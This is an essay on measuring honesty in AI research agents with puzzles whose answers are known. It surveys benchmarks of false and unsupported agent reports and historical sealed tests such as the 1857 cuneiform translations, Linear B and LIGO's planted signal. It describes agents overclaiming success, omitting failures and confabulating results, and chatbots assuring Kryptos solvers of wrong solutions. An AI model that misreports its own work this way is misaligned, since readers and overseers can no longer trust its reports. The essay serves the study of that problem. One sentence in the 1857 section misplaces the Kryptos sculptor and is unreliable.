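# Long-unsolved puzzles with known answers as tests of honesty in AI research agents

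## What a test with a known answer can measure

A research agent is a language model that works through a research problem largely on its own and writes a report at the end. Software around the model, called a harness, gives it tools such as a search engine and a place to run code, repeats its attempts and checks its output. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write and run code, carry out experiments and present the results in documents that look like finished research. Readers often never see the code, logs or intermediate files, so they must judge the work from the report alone. One way to find out whether they should believe it is to give agents problems that look open but whose answers somebody already knows or will soon learn, and then compare the agents' reports with those answers.

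Agents' reports are worth checking. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports that agents wrote for software developers. They found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the agent's own records, though some of the unsupported claims may still be true. Reports can also leave out most of what an agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' accounts of their sessions with the logs and found that the accounts mentioned about one action in eleven.

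A developer who doubts a coding agent can run the program. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported repairing a database, but the same errors came back when the user restarted the server. A claimed solution to an open research problem can seldom be checked so quickly. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI systems 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics and had four models judge the results. For the same 82 submissions from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the four judges counted 15, 13, 9 and 9 problems as solved. The judges also noted where a submission claimed more than its argument supported. Among the reviews that reached a decision on this point, the share that found such overclaiming ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which model wrote the submission and which one judged it. Without a long reading by experts, nobody can tell which judge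 was right.

With a known answer, a tester can settle whether an agent's central claim is correct without following the agent's method or finding its prose convincing. Here a *sealed answer* is a correct answer that the tester keeps from the agent until the agent has reported, and an *answer key* is the record of correct answers against which the tester checks reports. The key can be incomplete, though. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that, for short factual questions, a reply that doesn't match the key may be a valid answer that the key lacks.

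### Truth, record and report

When an agent finishes its work, the truth, the agent's record (its commands, their output, and its notes), and its report can all differ from one another. The report is accurate if it agrees with the truth, and honest if it agrees with the record.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) drew this distinction more formally in an earlier paper, *The MASK Benchmark*. A model is inaccurate when what it believes differs from the truth. It lies when what it states differs from what it believes and it means the reader to accept the statement. They first put each model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, then asked it about the same fact three times without that pressure to find out what it believed. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Those models are now outdated,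 but a tester who had measured only their accuracy would have drawn the wrong conclusion about their honesty.

It is hard to elicit what an agent "believes" after hours of work, so tests of agents tend to use the record of that work instead. For example, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ask only whether the agent's transcript contradicts its report, whatever the agent intended. Because an outside reader sees the report and not the belief, accuracy here compares the report with the truth, whereas Ren and colleagues compared the belief (B) with the truth.

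On these definitions, an agent can make an honest error. A very short coded message can have two readable decipherments under two different keys. If an agent finds one of them, tests it, sees sensible English and reports what it found, its report matches its record but may still be wrong. An agent can also guess the right reading and falsely claim to have ruled out every other key, when it tried only forty. Checking the reading against the known answer would not reveal that false claim, but checking the agent's record would.

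A known answer measures accuracy directly by identifying false claims, but to judge honesty, someone must also look into the record to see whether the agent could have known better. Checking the record can err in either direction. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims in papers written by agents and found that roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these misplaced numbers. Human readers could trace most of the claims that the team's stricter checker failed to certify, so failing such a check doesn't show that a claim is false.

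### One cipher, several reports

An invented case helps explain the terms for what can go right or wrong in a report. An archive has a coded letter of twelve lines and keeps its plaintext locked in a drawer. It gives an agent the coded letter and one phrase from the plaintext, "the harbour master". Codebreakers call a known phrase like this a *crib*. After a night's work, the agent has a table of letter substitutions that turns lines 1 to 4 into good English and lines 5 to 12 into gibberish. All of this is in the agent's record.

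If the agent writes that it has deciphered the letter, that is an *overclaim*, a report of more success or more completed work than the evidence available to the agent supports. If it prints the four readable lines and the table but never mentions the other eight lines, that is an *omission*, which leaves out a gap or a failure without stating anything false. Omissions are hard to catch with an answer key because every line the agent printed matches the plaintext. *Confabulation* is invented content that the agent presents as if it had found it, such as eight lines of plausible period prose about a cargo of salt when no cipher key produces that text.

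The agent could also abstain by saying "I have no solution to this letter." An *abstention* covers both refusing to answer and stating that the search found nothing. It is honest, but it leaves out the four good lines. A *partial-progress report* would give lines 1 to 4, state that the table fails from line 5 onwards, and suggest, as a guess, that the writer changed keys there. It separates what the agent established from what it did not, and is far more useful than an abstention to a reader who wants to continue the work.

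*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. If the agent marks ten words in the first four lines as doubtful and gives each an 80% chance of being right, about eight should match the plaintext. If only four match, the agent was overconfident, even though it marked the words as doubtful.

These labels apply to statements, so one reply can receive several. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that do not exist, and the right response is to say that they don't. It examined 64 replies in which a model had properly declined and found false or invented information about related matters in 17.2% of them.

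### Four ways to have the answer

A test can use a question whose answer someone has withheld, such as a result that a mathematician has proved but not yet published. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the First Proof tests, which take questions of this kind from their contributors' own research. These are real research problems, but there are few of them, and each is useful as a test only until its author publishes the answer.

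A tester can instead plant the answer, by enciphering a new text or hiding a defect in a set of files. The tester then knows for certain what there is to find, and can make as many items as they have patience for. However, the task may resemble real research only loosely, and an agent that notices this may behave differently.

Some questions are settled by later events. Nobody knows next month's election result when the agent makes its forecast, so the agent cannot have seen the answer. The tester has to wait for the result, and needs many forecasts to judge calibration, because a single outcome is little evidence of whether "70% likely" was a good estimate.

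In the remaining case, the answer is already in print, but the people who call the problem open have overlooked it. Jenne and colleagues collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers, had one model pick out those that were still open, and then ran a stronger model over 2,261 of them as a second filter, which removed 337. They added the second filter because another team had closely examined 20 questions from its own similar collection and found that 30% were potentially answerable from earlier work. Overlooked answers can cause *leakage*, which means that the agent gets the answer in some way other than by solving the problem. It may find the old paper with a search engine or may have seen it in training. A correct answer then shows little about the agent's ability to discover anything, but the problem can still test its honesty, since the agent either credits the old paper or presents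 the result as its own.

### Twenty puzzles

Suppose a tester has the answers to 20 puzzles and gives the puzzles to two agents. Both solve the same 6. Agent A claims to have solved those 6 and 4 others, and admits it failed on the remaining 10. Agent B claims to have solved 19 and admits it failed on 1.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved and claimed | 6 | 6 |
| Not solved, but claimed | 4 | 13 |
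| Not solved, and admitted | 10 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 6 of 20 = 30% | 6 of 20 = 30% |
| Share of claims that are true | 6 of 10 = 60% | 6 of 19 = 32% |
| False-claim rate | 4 of 14 = 29% | 13 of 14 = 93% |

The *false-claim rate* is the share of problems the agent did not solve on which it claimed success. Its denominator is the 14 failures, because the agent chooses between admitting failure and pretending to have succeeded only when it has failed. The two agents are equally accurate, but most of what A claims is true, while about two thirds of what B claims is false. A reader without the answer key can therefore rely on A's reports much more than on B's.

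The share of true claims mixes honesty with skill. An agent that solves 16 of the 20 puzzles and falsely claims to have solved the other four has a share of 80%, better than A's, but a false-claim rate of 100%. That rate is also imprecise because it rests on only four failures, and better agents will leave even fewer to count. The false-claim rate isn't enough by itself, because an agent that abstains from everything scores a perfect zero. It also counts honest errors together with overclaims, so testers would need A's record to judge whether its four false claims were dishonest.

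Tests of factual recall already use nearly the same measure. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, count correct answers (c), partly correct ones (p), incorrect ones (i) and abstentions (a), and define

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy in that test, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. The benchmark's overall score is 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), so a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds. Agent A would score 10 and Agent B −35. A model that never answered would score 0, and would have ranked fourth among 36 in 2025.

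In newer models, higher accuracy still does not guarantee a lower hallucination rate. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. When Fable 5.1 appeared in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its accuracy at 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, and its hallucination rate at 72.6%, up from 63.6%. That is about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per hundred questions, and the overall score did not change. These figures measure factual recall, which is a much smaller task than research, and do not show how the same models report on a week's work.

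### When "too hard" stops being safe

Testers once had an easy way to measure false claims without an answer key. They could pick a famous unsolved problem, assume the agent would fail, and count any claim of success as false. Experimenters call this kind of test item a negative control, a case where they know there should be no positive result.

The assumption no longer holds. Jenne and colleagues gave GPT models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers, with up to three attempts at each and a median cost of under two dollars per attempt. The models proposed a proof or a counterexample for 125 of them, and 84% of these passed a review by a fresh copy of the same model. No expert checked them, but if experts rejected half of those that passed, about a quarter of the 200 conjectures would still be settled. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey, found 717 named open problems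 in papers that made substantial use of AI, of which 103 remained open and 93 were partly resolved. OpenAI's release of October 2026 added results on hundreds more. Two of the problems compiled in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) were resolved while the paper was being prepared.

A control that fails in this way makes both the accuracy and the false-claim rate wrong. Suppose the 14 puzzles that Agent A "failed" were only believed to be too hard, and two of its four supposedly false claims were correct. Its accuracy is then 8 of 20, or 40%, and its false-claim rate is 2 of 12, or 17%, rather than the 29% the tester reported by counting two discoveries as false claims.

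Loose wording causes a related problem. Some of the counterexamples that Jenne and colleagues collected were trivial objects, such as a graph with a single point, which refuted a conjecture as written but probably not as intended. A claim to have refuted the conjecture this way is literally true but useless to the people who posed it, so a tester has to decide beforehand how to count it.

One remedy is to check answers by machine. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) sets 68 conjectures that were open as of August 2026 and accepts only a proof or disproof that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. This method can confirm a true claim even when no human knew the answer. It is less good at showing that a claim is false, because a model may have a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean.

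A negative control stays valid as models improve only if the tester knows there is nothing to find, and the surest way to know this is to design the test that way. *PhantomBench* does this with questions about invented things. The equivalent for ciphers is a page of random letters, which contains no message, so any plaintext an agent claims to have recovered from it is a confabulation.

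## Sealed tests of human researchers: cuneiform, Linear B and gravitational waves

Scholars and physicists set sealed tests for one another long before AI agents existed. In London in 1857, four men sealed their translations of the same Assyrian inscription so that examiners could compare them. In 1953, a clay tablet excavated too late to help the decipherer of Linear B provided a check on his readings. In 2010, a few physicists hid a fake signal in their colleagues' data to see what the colleagues would report.

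### Four translations of one inscription

By the 1850s Edward Hincks, an Irish clergyman, and Sir Henry Rawlinson, an army officer, had proposed a way of reading Assyrian cuneiform, the wedge-shaped script of ancient Mesopotamia. In their system, a group of wedges stood for a syllable, but not always the same one. Critics objected that a translator with so much freedom could find almost anything in a text, and that the Assyrians themselves could never have read such writing. According to the British Library (2014), this scepticism led to the sealed test.

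William Henry Fox Talbot, a pioneer of photography, had an early copy of an inscription of King Tiglath-Pileser I. Rawlinson was overseeing its publication and planned to translate it. Talbot thought that if other scholars endorsed Rawlinson's translation after it was published, doubters would attribute their agreement to his authority. So in March 1857 Talbot sent his own translation, under seal, to the Royal Asiatic Society in London. On Rawlinson's motion, the Society's council asked Rawlinson, Hincks and Jules Oppert, a German-French scholar, for sealed translations too. The sculptor of the Kryptos cipher kept its plaintext, but nobody had a correct translation of the inscription, so the examiners could only compare the four attempts with one another.

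The Royal Asiatic Society printed the translations side by side in its journal in 1861, as *Comparative Translations*, with the examiners' reports. The four translators had worked under unequal conditions. Rawlinson translated everything, and Talbot translated everything except the passages he found obscure. Hincks received his copy late and finished 28 of the 54 paragraphs. Oppert translated 21 from his own defective copy and wrote in English, which the examiners regretted.

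Two of the examiners, the historian George Grote and the Dean of St Paul's, found the similarities between the translations "very remarkable". A third, the Egyptologist Gardner Wilkinson, thought they were as similar as four independent translations of an Egyptian historical inscription would be. The translations by Hincks and Rawlinson, who had studied the script longest, agreed most closely.

The Society's president, H. H. Wilson, went through the text paragraph by paragraph and listed the failures as well as the matches. One paragraph names 39 countries, and the three men who translated it read nearly all the names alike. In Rawlinson's and Talbot's translations, the king defeats 4,000 soldiers at a place called Tsugi and carries off 25 gods. Oppert's also has 25 gods, but 6,000 soldiers. Rawlinson translated the king's hunting trophies as wild buffaloes and Hincks translated them as elephants,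 while Talbot left the Assyrian word, *amsi*, untranslated. A group of 300 fugitives were "heretics" in one version and "female slaves" in another. Rawlinson had noted that one paragraph was very difficult, and his version of it bore no resemblance to the others.

The translators also showed where they were unsure. Rawlinson put question marks in brackets after doubtful words. Talbot, Hincks and Oppert left gaps, and Talbot also said that one passage was obscure. Grote and the Dean noticed that where the versions differed badly, each translator had often marked the passage as doubtful. These were partial-progress reports in the sense of the previous section. The doubts tended to fall where the errors were, which is good evidence of honesty as well as skill.

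The translations of the opening lines of the Tiglath-pileser inscription can now be checked against a modern edition, Oracc's *Tiglath-pileser I 01*. In that edition, the god Ashur is the "sustainer of kingship". Rawlinson and Talbot came close to this, but Oppert wrote that Ashur "takes off royalty", which is nearly the opposite, and did not mark the phrase as doubtful. Only Oppert had the modern reading of the sun god as "judge" of heaven. Rawlinson read the storm god's name as Vul, Talbot as Yem, Hincks as Iv and Oppert as Ao. Scholars now read it as Adad. Yet the three who translated the opening all had him sending storms or floods, so they understood what kind of god he was even though they could not read his name.

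### How much agreement proves

Wilson saw the weakness in the experiment. The translators read proper names alike partly because they had all adopted the sign values that Rawlinson and Hincks had already proposed. If any of those values were wrong, all four translators would read the same wrong name from the same signs, and sealing their translations would not prevent it.

Agreement among translators is much weaker evidence if they may have shared a source, as a rough calculation shows. If a word has ten equally plausible readings and a wrong method amounts to guessing among them, four translators guessing independently would all agree once in 1,000 times (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10). If the right method always gives the same reading, agreement is 1,000 times as likely under the right method as under a wrong one. But if there is a one-in-five chance that translators using a wrong method all took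 the word from the same mistaken list, the probability that they agree rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 0.2, and agreement is only 5 times as likely under the right method. A fifth translator with the same list would add almost no evidence. The problem is severe when ten runs of one language model reach the same answer, or when a fresh copy of a model approves the model's own proof.

The translators' agreement about meaning was stronger evidence than their agreement about names. Translators who share a wrong table of sign values can still read the same names, but they would rarely produce the same connected story of campaigns, tribute and temple repairs. They did share some ideas about vocabulary, since they all took the language to be a relative of Hebrew. Wilson accordingly thought that the test had established the sign values "almost definitively", but that the meanings of many common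 words remained uncertain.

A magazine of the time, reproduced in STEM Publishing's *The Scriptural Museum*, reported that Rawlinson had shown a meeting of the Society sheets of a Tiglath-Pileser text about a restored temple. If that meeting came before the other translators finished, they could also have learned the gist of some passages there, but that would not explain their agreement on dozens of place names. Talbot, at least, had drafted his translation six weeks before he proposed the test, in a notebook now held by the British Library.

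Torres Torres, a historian of the decipherment, writes that the Society officially accepted the decipherment on 29 May 1857, but the joint report of that date is more guarded. Grote and the Dean certified that the versions agreed, declined to judge how Hincks and Rawlinson had arrived at their system, and left the public to decide how far the agreement supported that system. A sceptic could therefore accept the whole report and still object that the translators shared sign values. Talbot continued to make the case in *Assyrian Texts Translated*, a later set of translations that he had again prepared without contact with other scholars, where he called agreement between independent inquirers a cogent argument.

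### A tablet with pictures

The decipherers of Linear B had the same difficulty a century later, until an archaeologist resolved it by accident. Linear B is a script of about eighty syllable signs, plus pictures and numerals, found on clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece. In 1952 Michael Ventris, a young English architect, announced that it recorded an early form of Greek. Chadwick, a Cambridge philologist who joined Ventris that summer, gives a first-hand account in *The Decipherment of Linear B* (1970).

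Ventris began by arranging signs in a grid, where signs in the same row shared a consonant and signs in the same column shared a vowel, though he did not yet know which ones. He worked this out mainly from word endings. If a language has pairs like *domino* and *domina*, the two final signs probably begin with the same consonant. He then guessed a few values. Sign 08 was probably *a* because it began so many words, and some other signs resembled ones in a later, already deciphered script from Cyprus. He looked for Amnisos, a harbour near the Cretan palace of Knossos, and found one suitable word, 08-73-30-12, which would be *a-mi-ni-so*. Because of the grid, each new value constrained many others. Another common word, 70-52-12, now read *?o-no-so*, which suggested *ko-no-so*, or Knossos. Greek words appeared only after this, and Ventris at first expected the idea that the language was Greek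 to lead to absurdities.

Chadwick, who had copied the grid from a colleague, spent four days transcribing tablets and found 23 plausible Greek words, some of them new to Ventris. The two men had also separately arrived at some of the same further sign values. Chadwick thought this left only two possibilities, that the decipherment was right or that Ventris had planted the evidence. A third was that a wrong grid had led them both to the same values, since both were extending it with the same knowledge of Greek. They seem to have seen this risk, as they joked that joint authorship guaranteed at least "a shared delusion".

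Meanwhile the American archaeologist Carl Blegen was digging at Pylos, in southern Greece. *The Pylos Ta Series and the Process of Inventorying Ritual Objects* (2023) dates the discovery of the tablet now called PY Ta 641 to his 1952 season, while Ventris and Chadwick were writing up their evidence. Nobody could study the tablet until workers had cleaned it over the winter. In May 1953 Blegen wrote to Ventris that he had tried the proposed syllable values on it himself. The tablet had drawings beside the words, showing tripods and pots, some with handles and some without.

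| What the tablet shows | What Ventris's values give | Greek sense |
|---|---|---|
| Tripods, numeral 2 | *ti-ri-po-de* | "two tripods" |
| Tripod, numeral 1 | *ti-ri-po* | "tripod" |
| Pot with four handles | *qe-to-ro-we* | "four-eared" |
| Pots with three handles, numeral 2 | *ti-ri-o-we-e* | "three-eared", in the form for two |
| Pot with no handles | *a-no-we* | "without ears" |

Greek speakers regularly called a pot's handles its ears, and early Greek had special endings for exactly two of a thing. Ventris's values therefore predicted the objects, the number of handles and, in places, the numeral. He could not have adjusted them to fit a tablet he had never seen, and the meaning of the drawings did not depend on his decipherment. Blegen asked in his letter, "Is coincidence excluded?" Chadwick called the odds against it astronomical, although he did not calculate them. Emmett Bennett,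 the leading editor of the tablets, had been wavering for months and now accepted the decipherment. Ernst Sittig had already said that he would drop his rival decipherment, and he wrote that the tablet removed all doubt.

### The objections to the tablet

Critics found flaws in the match. One pot has the numeral 1 beside an adjective in the form used for two. Chadwick replied that the scribe had slipped because he was already thinking of the next entry, which was for two pots. One tripod apparently has its legs burnt off, and critics asked why anyone would list a useless pot. Chadwick pointed out that other tablets list unserviceable chariot wheels. No known Greek word fits *qe-to*, the name of the three narrow-necked jars, and scholars could not agree on how to translate the descriptions of the tripods. These objections are fair, but they concern a few words that are not central to the match,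 and they do not explain why the words for three and four stand beside pots with three and four handles.

The loose spelling was a more serious worry. Linear B omits many consonants, so a sign such as *ka* can stand for as many as seventy syllables. A word of three such signs would have 70³ = 343,000 possible readings, and a patient scholar might turn almost anything into Greek. Chadwick answered that many combinations rule one another out, and that a reading must be a real word that suits its context. Palaima (2017) discusses a sceptic's anecdote in which the names of a group of fellows, written in Linear B syllables, could pass for the names of Greek gods. He points out that neither the sceptic's own name nor those of five other critics of the decipherment yield a god, so the spelling rules pass this small negative control.

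According to Chadwick, the Edinburgh professor A. J. Beattie complained in *Mr. Ventris' Decipherment of the Minoan Linear B Script* that nobody outside knew which words Ventris had used to set the signs' sound values. If Ventris had chosen a value to make a word Greek, using that word as evidence would be circular. Chadwick admitted that his and Ventris's first article had not clearly explained the order of discovery. He replied that the same values recurred in many words, so a wrong value would make some of them come out wrong.

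The complaint fails for the words on PY Ta 641 if Ventris had not seen the tablet. According to an encyclopaedia article, *PY Ta 641*, Beattie alleged in 1958 that Ventris had seen a copy or photograph of it before finishing the decipherment. Blegen answered that the tablet had stayed locked away until late July 1952, after Ventris had declared in June that the language was Greek, and could not be read until the next year. In 1959 Beattie claimed instead that Ventris had seen a similar tablet and destroyed it. Both claims were accusations of leakage, and Blegen could rebut the first only because he could say where the tablet had been and when.

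In 1955, Chadwick found a second unseen object in the museum at Iraklion, in Crete. It was a fragment that fitted a famous tablet with drawings of horse-like heads, and it supplied the missing words, *i-qo* and *o-no*, which match the Greek for horses and asses. The museum's director, who had been unconvinced, began to change his mind.

Ventris and Chadwick had also been careful about what they claimed. They called their first article "Evidence for Greek Dialect in the Mycenaean Archives" and did not say that they had deciphered the script. They marked seven of the 65 sign values they printed as tentative. By Chadwick's later count, one value was completely wrong and a few others needed small changes.

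### The envelope at LIGO

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space that travel from violent events such as the merger of two black holes. In 2010 nobody had detected one directly. The LIGO observatory, with detectors in Washington state and Louisiana, was searching for them together with the Virgo detector in Italy. The analysts had agreed to a test in which a few chosen colleagues could secretly move the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing wave. These colleagues would record what they had done in a sealed envelope. According to LIGO's account, the envelope might describe no signals, one, or more.

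On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared in both LIGO detectors. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists on duty nicknamed it the Big Dog and asked astronomers to point telescopes there. Everyone knew it might be a fake, but they agreed to treat it as real.

Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011) explain in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* how they judged whether noise could have produced the signal. They shifted one detector's record against the other's by multiples of five seconds, much longer than a wave needs to travel between the sites, so any match in the shifted data had to be an accident. Four months of data, shifted in every possible way, gave the equivalent of 200,000 years of accidental matches. Five of these matches were at least as strong as the signal, a rate of one in 40,000 years. Because the search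 had covered six categories of event, they divided the 40,000 years by six, which gave a rate of roughly one in 7,000 years. Over the 0.47 years of data they had searched, the probability of an accidental match that strong was therefore 7 × 10⁻⁵.

All five accidental matches paired the signal in one detector with noise in the other. When the team left out the eight seconds around the signal, the five matches disappeared and the signal looked even rarer, but the team still used the less impressive figure. They also reported a loud burst of noise in the Louisiana detector nine seconds before the signal, and repeated the analysis without it to check that it had not affected the result.

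The collaboration drafted a paper, "Evidence for the Direct Detection of Gravitational Waves from a Black Hole Binary Coalescence". A separate committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, at a meeting in Arcadia, California, attended by 300 people in person and another 100 by video, the physicist Jay Marx opened the envelope and revealed that the Big Dog signal was a fake.

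The draft's main claim was therefore false, but the researchers had reported it honestly. They had correctly ruled out accidental noise and every instrumental cause they could think of. The probability of 7 × 10⁻⁵ measured only how often noise would imitate a signal, not how likely a colleague was to plant one. Nobody outside was misled, because the envelope was always going to be opened before publication.

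The answer key contained errors that would have led a hasty examiner to mark the analysts wrong on two points. The envelope described a black hole and a neutron star, a much lighter object, but the analysts had found two black holes. It also put the source far from Canis Major, where the analysts had placed it. Within hours the team traced both discrepancies to the software that had produced the fake signal. The software used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error at one detector. Once the team allowed for these bugs, the analysis gave the right values.

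An earlier exercise had exposed a fault in the search itself. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes a planted signal that one of the team's data-quality rules threw out because of ground vibration at the Louisiana site. The team thought it would probably have pursued such a candidate anyway, by showing that the vibration had not caused it. Without the planted signal, the team might not have learned that the rule could discard a real signal.

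Knowing about the envelope affected the participants. One recalled in Nautilus that the uncertainty "really messed with our minds", as the team worked as hard as it could on what might be a joke. Slides from LIGO (2017) describe this uncertainty as a strength, because anyone who felt sure that the signal was real, or sure that it was fake, had a reason to doubt it. People who plant defects to test AI agents must also decide what the agent should know. LIGO told its researchers that there might be a test, but not when.

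Because LIGO had tested its researchers with planted signals, the team had to show that nobody had planted the first real wave it detected, in September 2015. Evans (2015) reported that there had been no authorised injection, and that the team did not know how to make one at the time. Investigators then had to consider unauthorised injections, including forged data files and hidden hardware.

### Which failures each test would catch

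| Failure | Comparing sealed answers | An unseen object | A planted signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solver invents a passage | Yes, if others tackled the same passage | Only if the object bears on it | Only if it concerns the planted signal |
| All solvers share a wrong assumption | No | Yes, if the object depends on it | Only if the planter does not share it |
| A solver fits the solution to familiar data | Not if the others fit theirs the same way | Yes | Yes, if the fit fails on the new signal |
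| A solver hides failed attempts | No | No | Only if someone checks the records |
| A solver claims a find where there is nothing | No | No | No |

LIGO's test was weaker than it looks, because the people who planted the signal and the people who searched for it used the same theory to calculate what a merger should look like. The searchers would have found the fake signal even if that theory had been wrong. The tripod tablet did not have this weakness, because a Bronze Age scribe wrote it long before Ventris devised his grid.

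The last row matters most for overclaiming. The Assyrian inscription and the Pylos tablet both had a meaning, so neither could expose a scholar who would have read meaning into random scratches. At LIGO, an empty envelope would not have proved a claimed detection false, because a signal that nobody had planted might have been a real wave. The team guarded against false alarms by using time-shifted data, where no real wave could produce a match. Every match there was therefore false, and the team could count them.

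## Kryptos K4: a sealed answer and many false solutions

Kryptos is a copper sculpture by the American artist Jim Sanborn that has stood at the headquarters of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in Virginia since November 1990. It carries four enciphered messages, K1 to K4. Codebreakers solved the first three in the 1990s. The fourth has 97 letters, and nobody has publicly shown how to turn them into the plaintext. Sanborn wrote the plaintext himself, so unlike the examiners of 1857, he could tell each person who claimed a solution whether it was right.

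### The cipher and its cribs

Sanborn enciphered K1 and K2 with a Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet by an amount set by a repeating keyword. The keywords were "palimpsest" and "abscissa". In K3 he kept the letters and changed their order. According to Scientific American's *How the World's Most Famous Code Was Cracked*, at least three parties solved these messages independently: a National Security Agency team in 1992, a CIA analyst working by hand in 1998, and the computer scientist Jim Gillogly in 1999.

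For K4, Sanborn worked with Edward Scheidt, a retired CIA cryptographer. Roeder (2025), in *Jim Sanborn's Secret*, a magazine profile, quotes Sanborn as calling it a solid system that he had then tampered with, in a way he would not disclose. He has released four cribs:

| Position in K4 | On the sculpture | In the plaintext | Year released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | FLRV | EAST | 2020 |
| 26–34 | QQPRNGKSS | NORTHEAST | 2020 |
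| 64–69 | NYPVTT | BERLIN | 2010 |
| 70–74 | MZFPK | CLOCK | 2014 |

These 24 letters are a quarter of the message, and they rule out some simple methods. The E of EAST became F, while the E of NORTHEAST became G, so Sanborn did not just swap each letter for a fixed substitute. He also did not use a Vigenère cipher alone with a short keyword. Turning E into F takes a shift of 1 place, and turning A into L takes a shift of 11. The thirteen shifts for EASTNORTHEAST are 1, 11, 25, 2, 3, 2, 24, 24, 6, 2, 10, 0 and 25. With a keyword of twelve letters or fewer, the opening shift of 1 would have to repeat within this list, and it doesn't. Sanborn's scrambled alphabet from K1 and K2 gives different shifts, but they don't fit a short keyword either. An agent that reported only this, and noted that a second layer of encipherment could still hide a short keyword, would have written a correct partial-progress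 report.

### A dozen claims a day

Roeder wrote that submissions were arriving at a rate of "some dozen per day" in the summer of 2025, which would be over 4,000 a year. By then, Sanborn had corresponded with tens of thousands of people about the sculpture and charged $50 to consider a solution. Elonka Dunin, a retired game developer who runs a well-known website about Kryptos, heard about once a week from someone who claimed to have solved K4.

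None of these figures separates AI-assisted solutions from the rest. The main evidence that AI increased the numbers is Sanborn's own testimony. He told the journalist Steven Levy that they had "increased dramatically", according to Boing Boing's *CIA Kryptos sculptor disgusted by flood of wrong AI solutions* (March 2025). He also said that the tone had changed, because people who had used a chatbot were certain they were right. Gizmodo's *Chatbots Convinced Idiots They Cracked the Code on a Sculpture* reproduces some of their messages, including one from a person who claimed to have needed only three hours. *Project Kryptos*, by Paradigm, the investment firm that later bought Sanborn's answer, also mentions an "explosion" of unsuccessful AI-assisted attempts but gives no number.

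Sanborn blames the chatbots. "It's telling you what you want to hear," he told Roeder. He may well be right, but the emails he receives cannot be used to estimate how often chatbots make false claims, because people whose chatbot admitted failure had no reason to write to him. He also saw the users' emails, and not necessarily their conversations with the chatbot, so some users may have overclaimed by leaving out that the chatbot had called its text a guess.

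### Why a false solution looks right

The people who write to Sanborn are often sincere, and their texts may read well and contain all four cribs. Whether that counts as evidence depends on how much freedom the solver had. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon gave a way to measure this. The *unicity distance* of a cipher is the length of ciphertext at which, on average, only one key still produces a meaningful message:

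unicity distance = key entropy ÷ redundancy per letter.

Key entropy is the number of bits needed to specify the key. If all keys are equally likely, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys. Redundancy is how much less information a letter of real text carries than a random letter. A random letter carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, but a letter of English text carries only about 1.5 because its neighbours make it partly predictable, so the redundancy of English is about 3.2 bits per letter.

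The key to a simple substitution cipher is a scrambled alphabet. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, so the key entropy is 88.4 bits. English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so with each additional letter of ciphertext, only about one in nine (2^3.2 ≈ 9) of the remaining wrong keys still gives plausible English. After about 28 letters (88.4 ÷ 3.2), only one key should be left. With a shorter message, a solver can find a plausible English reading that is wrong.

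| Cipher | Key entropy | Letters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Vigenère, random ten-letter key | 47 bits | 15 |
| Simple substitution | 88 bits | 28 |
| Vigenère, random ten-letter key and unknown scrambled alphabet | 135 bits | 42 |
| Random key as long as K4 | 456 bits | 142 |

K1 has 63 letters, more than the 42 that its type of cipher needs to have only one sensible reading, so the accepted reading is very unlikely to be wrong. K4, with 97 letters, would also have only one sensible reading if Sanborn were known to have used one of the first three ciphers in the table. With the cipher in the last row, a longer message would not help to single out one reading, because the key would grow with it.

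A solver who may choose a new shift for every letter can get any text of the same length. K4 begins OBKRU. In the ordinary alphabet, the Vigenère key UOHND turns these five letters into UNDER, and the key OAWWQ turns them into ABOVE. Nothing in the ciphertext favours one over the other. The solver can continue this way to the end, choosing the shifts at positions 22–34 and 64–74 to produce the cribs. The other 73 letters are free. At 1.5 bits per letter, there are about 2¹¹⁰, or 10³³, ways to fill them with passable English, all of which fit both the ciphertext and the cribs.

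A claimant rarely needs that much freedom. If a method allows ten readings of each letter, the choices add log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits per letter, slightly more than the 3.2 bits of redundancy that could expose a wrong reading, so no message would be long enough to show whether a solution is right. Reversing some rows, skipping letters or excusing a misspelling also uses up redundancy, though each may look harmless. Sanborn has, if anything, encouraged such methods. When a reporter asked him about the mathematics of K4, he replied, "Who says it is even a math solution?", according to Scientific American's *Final Clues to Mystery of CIA Kryptos Puzzle Released*.

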